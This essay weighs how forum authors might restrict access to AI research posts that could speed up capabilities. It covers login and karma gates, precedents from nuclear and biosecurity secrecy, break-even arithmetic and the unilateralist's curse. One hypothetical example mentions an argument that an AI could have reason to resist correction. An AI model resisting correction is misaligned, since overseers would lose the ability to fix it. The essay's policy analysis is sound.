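Leake wanted ideas about AI to stay among trusted alignment researchers. The first commenter on her post replied that it is hard to define that group in a way that is principled and not self-serving. The commenter read her objection to making AI more helpful as saying that such work was bad only if the users weren't "one of 'us'".

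The commenter then asked what Leake's reasoning would allow. Music generators won't end the world, but they attract money to AI and increase demand for chips. The commenter also asked about neuroscientists who build better models of how primates see, and whether Alan Turing or Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, should have published. The commenter thought that a rule against thinking about AI would come close to a rule against science and technology, but wasn't arguing that people should ignore the risks.

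One user answered that "us" meant researchers who are at all careful about the long-term effects of their work. That is not much help, since nearly everyone considers themselves careful. Habryka gave a better answer, based on incentives rather than character. Companies can make enormous profits from more capable AI while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe, so they will use any generally helpful tool to build dangerous systems faster. This explains why an author might want to keep something from companies, but not whom she should tell.

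A researcher who sends her training trick to three experts may not need a principle for choosing them, just as people show drafts to some friends and not others without having to defend the choice. The lack of a principle matters more for a list that a whole forum uses, because whoever keeps the list influences who can take part in the field.

Biosecurity again provides an example. The EA Forum user said that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, controlled access to all efforts to build the effective altruist biosecurity community. According to the user, its staff were especially cautious about hazards and had little time to explain their judgements, so junior people deferred to senior ones without understanding their reasons. A researcher who read a draft of the user's post said that many newcomers kept to a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light,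 and that even some experienced people seemed reluctant to explore others. These are the impressions of a few insiders, but alignment could plausibly face the same danger, since nobody knows which approach will work and a trusted group may reject the right one.

### Whether hiding a post draws attention to it

When EA Forum users discussed showing some posts only to logged-in readers, one of them warned of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws more attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house led hundreds of thousands of people to view it. The user thought effective altruism was especially exposed because it claims to be one of the most transparent movements. If journalists saw it hiding discussions, they would try harder to read them, and anyone could create an account.

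The same user feared that a gate would give members a false sense of security. Members who trusted it to protect embarrassing information about an organisation might come to trust it with information that could endanger humanity. An organisation can recover from a scandal about money or a political candidate, but a leak that greatly increases the risk of extinction might be irreversible. The user therefore wanted separate procedures for the two kinds of secret, and thought people should generally not hold private discussions on the EA Forum.

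The Streisand effect is easy to overestimate because we mostly hear about the attempts to hide something that failed. Journalists also have more reason to pursue a scandal than a post about the order of training examples. An unknown author's post could sit behind a login gate for years without anyone becoming curious about it.

A label is riskier because if LessWrong marked certain posts as restricted on the grounds that they might advance capabilities, an AI company would know which few of the site's many thousands of posts to read first. Leake similarly argued that authors who publish an idea and call it scary are still showing people which ideas are powerful. A gate should therefore attract less attention if authors also use it for ordinary reasons, such as an unfinished draft or a personal subject, and if the page doesn't say which reason applies.

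### Spies and the size of the group

A commenter objected to Leake's whole programme, arguing that a private community can't be both safe from spies and lively enough to solve alignment. Dividing the community into small compartments to stop spies would also bring back the rule Taylor described against colleagues asking about each other's projects.

One user thought privacy was possible in theory, but accepted that nobody had tested the methods and that secrecy wasn't worth its drawbacks for now. Another suggested that a single organisation could contain several small teams with different approaches, which would share their work only with one another. That would preserve some variety, though one disloyal employee could still see everything.

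The commenter who had brought up spies also criticised Leake's claim that even a slight benefit to capabilities is too much. The commenter said that someone who won't accept any benefit can't discuss AI with a group at all, so people have to decide how much they will accept. The same reasoning applies to leaks. A forum would have to exclude nearly everyone to prevent all leaks, but it can tolerate a few if it only wants to slow the spread of modest ideas.

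None of this matters much to an author with a single result. She may need only three experts, since she isn't asking a private group to solve alignment. The experts are also unlikely to attract a spy, because outsiders have no reason to think they know something valuable.

### Punishment by downvote

Forum users can discourage posts they consider dangerous by voting them down, even without a gate or a written rule. A hobbyist complained about this in *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards*. The hobbyist had built a program that produced cause-and-effect diagrams that language models could read, with questions to test how well a model reasoned about them. Before publishing it, the hobbyist asked on LessWrong whether it might be hazardous, and received downvotes without explanation.

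The hobbyist couldn't tell whether the downvotes meant that the project was dangerous or that readers found the question wrong or annoying, and so learned nothing about whether to publish. The hobbyist therefore planned to stop asking LessWrong and publish elsewhere. This kind of enforcement mainly affects conscientious authors, because careless ones don't ask.

There is little evidence for the complaint. One commenter pointed out that the question had been up for only a few hours, on a weekend, and had a score of 10 after five votes. That commenter had skimmed it and had nothing to say. Nobody in the discussion said they had downvoted it as hazardous. Still, the hobbyist was right that readers can't tell from a downvote whether the voter found a post dangerous or dull.

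The hobbyist wanted people who felt able to judge hazards to offer private reviews. If they wouldn't, they could publish guidelines for authors to apply on their own, or at least explain their objections in a comment or message. The EA Forum user who wrote about biosecurity made similar suggestions, including a manual and a trusted person newcomers could text to ask whether something was a hazard.

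Voters have an excuse for not explaining their votes publicly, since an explanation can spread the hazard, but they could explain in a private message. Writing the rule is harder, because senior biosecurity professionals have different thresholds for what counts as a hazard, and alignment researchers disagree at least as much. Even so, an author can learn from an imperfect rule what moderators object to, and can argue with it. A moderator who decides each case separately can achieve much of this by giving reasons, as Pace did with the post about the CDC.

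### How other fields handle dangerous information

Supporters of openness can point to computer security, where disclosure largely won. A commenter on Leake's post recalled that people had argued for decades about how to handle newly discovered flaws. The software's maker might ignore a private report or sue the person who sent it, while a public report might help attackers. The Antisec movement opposed publishing at all, because few people can work out how to exploit a flaw, but almost anyone can use an exploit once it is public. Leake's case resembles Antisec's in some ways. Antisec lost the argument, and many companies now pay outsiders to report flaws.

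The comparison doesn't apply to the researcher's training trick, because an AI company that hears about the trick has nothing to fix and will want to use it. Another commenter thought AI was currently closer to biology, and that researchers shouldn't publish work that makes AI more powerful until people can defend against the results quickly and reliably.

Computer security is a better guide for handling posts about weaknesses in safety methods. If a researcher found that a popular honesty test missed certain lies, she could warn developers privately before publishing so that they could improve the test.

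Nuclear physics is the usual example of successful secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured impure graphite, concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake held Germany back, but the episode shows that withholding one result can matter when a competitor is about to make a choice that depends on it.

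Physicists had advantages that a forum lacks. The few who understood the danger mostly knew one another, and governments soon backed their secrecy with the law. A bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can control even if the design leaks. The large AI companies already have the computers they need to use the researcher's trick, so they could use it once they learned of it.

Publishing only part of a result has proved difficult in pathogen research. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out details from two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. One difficulty was the lack of a working system for giving those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The following spring, after the scientists had revised the papers, the board supported publishing both, though it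 was divided over one of them, and the journals published them in 2012.

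## Weighing a restriction for a particular post

Rough arithmetic can help an author choose an access setting for a post, because she has to state how much of the post's benefit and how much of its harm she expects each gate to let through.

### A break-even calculation

Let *B* be the benefit of publishing openly and *H* the harm, both compared with publishing nothing. Behind a gate, a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm remain. The gate also has a fixed cost *F*, which covers the trouble of setting it up and any attention it attracts. Her options are then worth:

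- **Open publication:** *B − H*
- **A gate:** *bB − hH − F*
- **Withholding:** 0

*H* already includes the chance that no harm occurs, so a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 60 counts as 6. Asking whether an idea is new, tested and usable helps to estimate *H*.

The table is for a post with *B* = 10 and *F* = 0.5. All the numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *b* or *h* for any forum.

| *H* | Open | Login (*b* = 0.9, *h* = 0.8) | Karma (*b* = 0.5, *h* = 0.4) | Ten named readers (*b* = 0.3, *h* = 0.05) | Best choice |
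|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | Open |
| 6 | 4 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Open |
| 7.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Login |
| 12 | −2 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 1.9 | Named readers |
| 60 | −50 | −39.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 | Withhold |

Open publication is best until *H* reaches 7.5. Requiring a login is best only between 7.5 and 8, and sharing the post only with named readers is best from 8 to 50. Above 50, the author should keep the post to herself. The karma gate is not the best option at any value of *H*.

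A gate can beat both open publication and silence, at some level of harm, only if (*b − h*)*B* is greater than *F*. It has to let through a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, and the post's benefit has to be large enough for that difference to exceed the fixed cost. With the table's shares, login and karma gates don't meet this condition for any post with *B* below 5.

The result for karma depends heavily on *h*. If the karma gate lets through 0.1 of the harm instead of 0.4, it becomes the best choice from about *H* = 6.1 to *H* = 40. Login is then never the best choice, and the karma gate replaces named readers over most of the range where that option was best. So the author needs to know how many of the readers who could do harm already have enough karma.

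Even that number can mislead her if several readers work for the same company. Suppose five employees might read an open post, and any of them could take the idea to work. If each has a 30 per cent chance of having enough karma, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one gets in. To bring that down to about 10 per cent, each employee's chance would have to be only 2 per cent. A karma gate is therefore much weaker against a company with several forum users than against harm spread thinly over many unconnected readers.

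### What is known about readers and karma

A reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, a question about LessWrong's silent readers, put weekly numbers at roughly 40,000 logged-out users, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters. A login gate would therefore show a sign-in page to about ten in every eleven visitors, which seems hard to reconcile with a *b* of 0.9.

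The two are compatible if the people who contribute most are already logged in or would sign in when asked. Commenters have to log in anyway, and some logged-out visitors have accounts. According to *Data Analysis of LW*, an older study by a member of the site's team, LessWrong logged everyone out in March 2018, and people who only read had no need to log back in. Even so, with *h* at 0.8 and *B* at 10, a login gate is never worth using if it keeps less than 85 per cent of the benefit.

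In the same analysis, only about 5 per cent of new users were still returning three months after they joined, down from about 20 per cent in earlier years, though the analyst had little confidence in these numbers. If they are roughly right, a 90-day account-age gate would lose nearly everyone who registered to read one post, whether they meant to help or to copy it, although someone with a strong reason to come back could still set a reminder.

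In May 2026 LessWrong listed 183,988 accounts, about 46 times the earlier count of people who log in during a typical week. Nearly all are old enough to pass an age gate, so their owners could get through if they were still able to log in.

Its leaderboard also includes some people from AI companies. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had 28,478 karma, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had 17,153. Any threshold high enough to exclude people with such scores would also exclude nearly everyone else, since the fiftieth-highest score on the site was 15,875.

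Many readers have no karma. *No apparent Dunning-Kruger effect for LW participation* analysed an early survey of LessWrong in which 981 people reported their karma. Of these, 466 reported zero, which was the instructed answer for people without accounts. Median karma was 100 for people with doctorates, 8 for those with master's degrees and zero for those with bachelor's degrees. A gate set just above 100 would have excluded at least half of each group. People who answer a forum's survey are probably more involved than its other readers, so the share of all readers with no karma may have been higher.

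These figures describe the whole site, but an author mostly cares about particular people. She can list ten readers she wants and ten she would worry about, then look up their karma scores. *Forum Karma* describes a tool that shows how other people rated a user's comments and posts on LessWrong or the EA Forum. If eight people on each list would pass a karma gate, the gate does nothing useful for her.

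The benefit is even harder to estimate than the readership. In the comments on *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), one user calculated that the forum cost about $6.17 per hour of use, based on roughly 240 hours of use a day, and suspected that many users would not pay that much. Another replied that an hour there had added at least $400 to the value of his work. He had assumed, arrogantly by his own account, that his career would do at least $10 million of good, and guessed that the forum had increased his impact by 20 per cent. A conclusion that changes when *B* moves from 10 to 12 is unreliable if two users of the same site can disagree about the value of an hour by a factor of 65.

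### Three posts

The calculation is most useful when a wide range of guesses gives the same answer. The calculations for the posts below use the shares from the table unless the text gives others.

**A comment that points to a neglected public paper.** Someone wants to mention an old paper on training efficiency in a discussion. The paper is already public, so the benefit and harm are small, say *B* = 2 and *H* = 1. Posting openly is worth 1, and posting behind a login gate is worth 0.5. The gate's fixed cost alone equals a quarter of the benefit.

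If a login halves the harm by keeping the comment out of search results, it is better than both open posting and silence when *H* is between 1.4 and 2.6. But the gain is small. At *H* = 2, the comment is worth 0 if posted openly and 0.3 behind a login. A private message to a few people would be worth 0.5 if it took no effort to send and accounted for the same shares of benefit and harm as the ten named readers. The commenter could also cite the paper in a list without calling it important.

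**A conceptual alignment argument.** An author argues that a certain way of specifying goals would give an AI a reason to resist correction. The post contains no method for making AI more powerful. With *B* = 10 and *H* = 1, open publication is worth 9 and login 7.7. No gate would be the better choice unless the actual harm were more than seven times her estimate. She also can't predict which stranger will find the flaw in her argument, so limiting the post to ten named readers might keep even less than 0.3 of the benefit.

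A small chance of a very large harm can overturn the result in favour of open publication. Suppose the author thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her argument contains a missing piece of a much more powerful kind of AI, with a harm of 600. The expected harm rises to about 7, and open publication is still slightly better. At 2 per cent it rises to about 13, and sharing the post only with named readers is clearly better. Nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance of this from a 2 per cent chance. More careful arithmetic will not help an author who takes such a possibility seriously, so she should get someone else's opinion of the idea.

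**A tested training speed-up.** The researcher's draft contains her finding about honesty and her cheaper training order. The honesty finding has an assumed benefit of 8 and harm of 0.5, and the training order has an assumed benefit of 2 and harm of 12. If she treats the draft as one post, publishing it openly is worth −2.5, and the best option is to restrict it to ten named readers, which is worth 1.9.

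She does much better by splitting the draft. The honesty finding alone is worth 7.5 if published openly. The training order is worth −0.5 even with named readers, so she keeps it to herself. Even if leaving out the order makes the experiment harder to repeat and halves the benefit of the honesty finding, publishing the finding alone is still worth 3.5, nearly twice as much as putting the whole draft behind the best gate. No gate can achieve this, because everyone it admits sees both results.

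### When several people could publish

So far we have assumed that only the author can release the idea. If three other groups have found the same training trick, any of them can make it public, and the group with the most favourable view of publication will probably do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, it arises even when everyone wants the best for the world and is as likely to overestimate an action's value as to underestimate it.

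In the model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose publication has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone publishes by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent, and with ten the chance is over 80 per cent.

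People who know this can protect the group by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated this threshold for a case where the true values of actions vary around zero as much as people's errors do. In a group of two, each person should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and in a group of four, only if it exceeds 1. If the researcher's estimates are typically off by 3 points and three other groups have the trick, she should publish openly only if she estimates that this is better than silence by more than 3 points. A post with *B* = 10 and *H* = 6 meets this threshold, but one with *H* = 7.5 does not, although its estimated value is positive.

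A gate can make the unilateralist's curse worse. If a writer shows a trick to ten readers, eleven people can release it. Even a careful and loyal reader may do so after honestly concluding that the world would be better off knowing. The writer should therefore ask readers to agree beforehand not to publish on their own judgement, as well as to keep the secret.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the result depends on people acting on their first impressions. A more careful person would reason that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others thought publication was a bad idea. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, their silence is no longer evidence against publishing. The post shows that one stable solution is for people with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. In a group of 15 people whose impressions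 are right 75 per cent of the time, each person with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues had also discussed this kind of reasoning, but doubted that people could do it in practice.

An author writing about AI also can't easily tell why other groups haven't published the trick. They may have feared it, wanted a commercial advantage, or never found it. Only the first reason should make her more cautious.

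Asking several people is simpler. Suppose five people each judge correctly three times in four whether an idea should be public. If any one of them can publish, a harmful idea gets out 76 per cent of the time, and if any one of them can veto publication, they block a good idea equally often. A majority vote makes either mistake only about 10 per cent of the time. This counts against rules that require everyone's consent, such as Conjecture's rule for releasing a project, because under them the most pessimistic person decides. The calculation assumes that people make independent mistakes, which close colleagues often do not.

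When the information itself is dangerous, asking others about it can spread it. The researcher can avoid much of this risk by describing the effect without the method. She could tell three people that a change in training order saves a third of the computation in small models, and ask whether they would publish such a result. She should collect their answers before they talk to one another, and include at least one person who usually favours openness.

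Accurate advice about a post's harm can add more value than any gate. Suppose a post has *B* = 10 and its harm is equally likely to be 2 or 16. If the author can't tell which, she has to plan for the average of 9, and her best option is to restrict the post to ten named readers, for a value of about 2.1. If an adviser could tell her the true figure, she would publish openly in the mild case, for a value of 8, and restrict the post to named readers in the bad one, for 1.7. The average is about 4.9, so the advice more than doubles the value of the post.

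Authors can also leave the decision to an institution. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, gave the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. They also tested a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest person decide, and in their model of five people it did nearly as well as the sophisticated calculation. The rule works because it leaves the group with one chance to make the mistake instead of five.

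There is a case against deferring too readily. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general approval, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors admitted that history does not clearly favour their principle. Many useful disclosures would have failed a vote. Ben Pace suggested a sensible boundary in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*. He did not treat criticism of the CDC as worrying unilateral action, because it was not a case in which 95 per cent of people thought it was bad and 5 per cent thought it was good. The researcher can reasonably follow her own judgement if her advisers split three to two, but if all five tell her not to publish, she should assume that she has missed something.

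### Testing a gate and lifting it

A forum operator can measure some of what an author has to guess. Most importantly, the operator can ask authors who select a gate what they would have done without it, and record the answers. In the example with *H* = 6, a login gate is worth slightly less than open publication (3.7 against 4) but much more than withholding the post. Offering the login gate is worthwhile if at least 8 per cent of authors who use it would otherwise have withheld their posts, compared with 48 per cent for the karma gate.

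At *H* = 12, by contrast, a post behind a login does net harm, so every author who posts only because the gate exists adds to the harm. The operator therefore also needs a few trusted people to rate how dangerous the gated posts are.

Beyond that, the operator could log:

- how many people reach the gate and turn back, and how many register or sign in;
- how many people read the post, and how many leave a comment that corrects or extends it;
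- how many people ask the author for access, and how long they wait;
- whether distinctive sentences from the post turn up in search engines, archives or other sites.

These records should include both views and votes. One user noted under *Data Analysis of LW* that ten upvotes from 15 views mean something quite different from ten upvotes from 100. At the time, LessWrong's team let only administrators see view counts, because Oliver Habryka feared that authors would start writing for clicks. The team also refused to share private data about individual users. A test can respect both policies by publishing combined totals for all gated posts.

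To estimate *b*, the operator could randomly gate half of a set of harmless posts whose authors agree to the experiment. Comment counts vary so much that detecting a small drop would take many posts. If open posts get ten comments on average, with a standard deviation of 12, the operator would need nearly 600 posts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop of two comments. About 90 in each group would be enough to detect a drop of five. Sign-ups are easier to measure, because a few popular posts can bring a thousand people to the gate.

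No such experiment can measure *h*, because the operator would have to publish dangerous posts openly for comparison, and a company that used a leaked idea would have no reason to mention it. The absence of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that a gate works.

The operator should decide what counts as failure before the test begins. A login gate has failed if copies of the text regularly appear on a public site within days, if most authors who use it say they would otherwise have posted openly, or if people whom authors invite can't get in. Delays in approving new accounts could cause this last problem on the EA Forum. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, nobody was officially processing new users at weekends, and some waited several days. If the gate admitted only approved accounts, an invited expert who registered on a Friday might lose interest before being approved.

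Restrictions should also expire unless the author renews them, because the harm from an idea usually falls as other people find it. Suppose *H* starts at 12 and halves every year while *B* stays at 10. Restricting the post to named readers is the best choice at first, but after about eight months *H* drops below 7.5 and open publication becomes better. An author who expects this could set the post to open after eight months, with a reminder a week beforehand to check whether anything has changed.

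A restriction should end early if another group publishes the same method or a complete copy of the post becomes easy to find. The gate then stops almost none of the harm (*h* is near 1), so it cannot do better than open publication, and it inconveniences only the people who respect it. A suspected leak to one company is different, because the gate may still keep the idea from that company's competitors.

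When a restriction ends, the software should make the post public under its original date and keep it off the front page. A public list of newly released posts would attract attention to them, as a warning label does.
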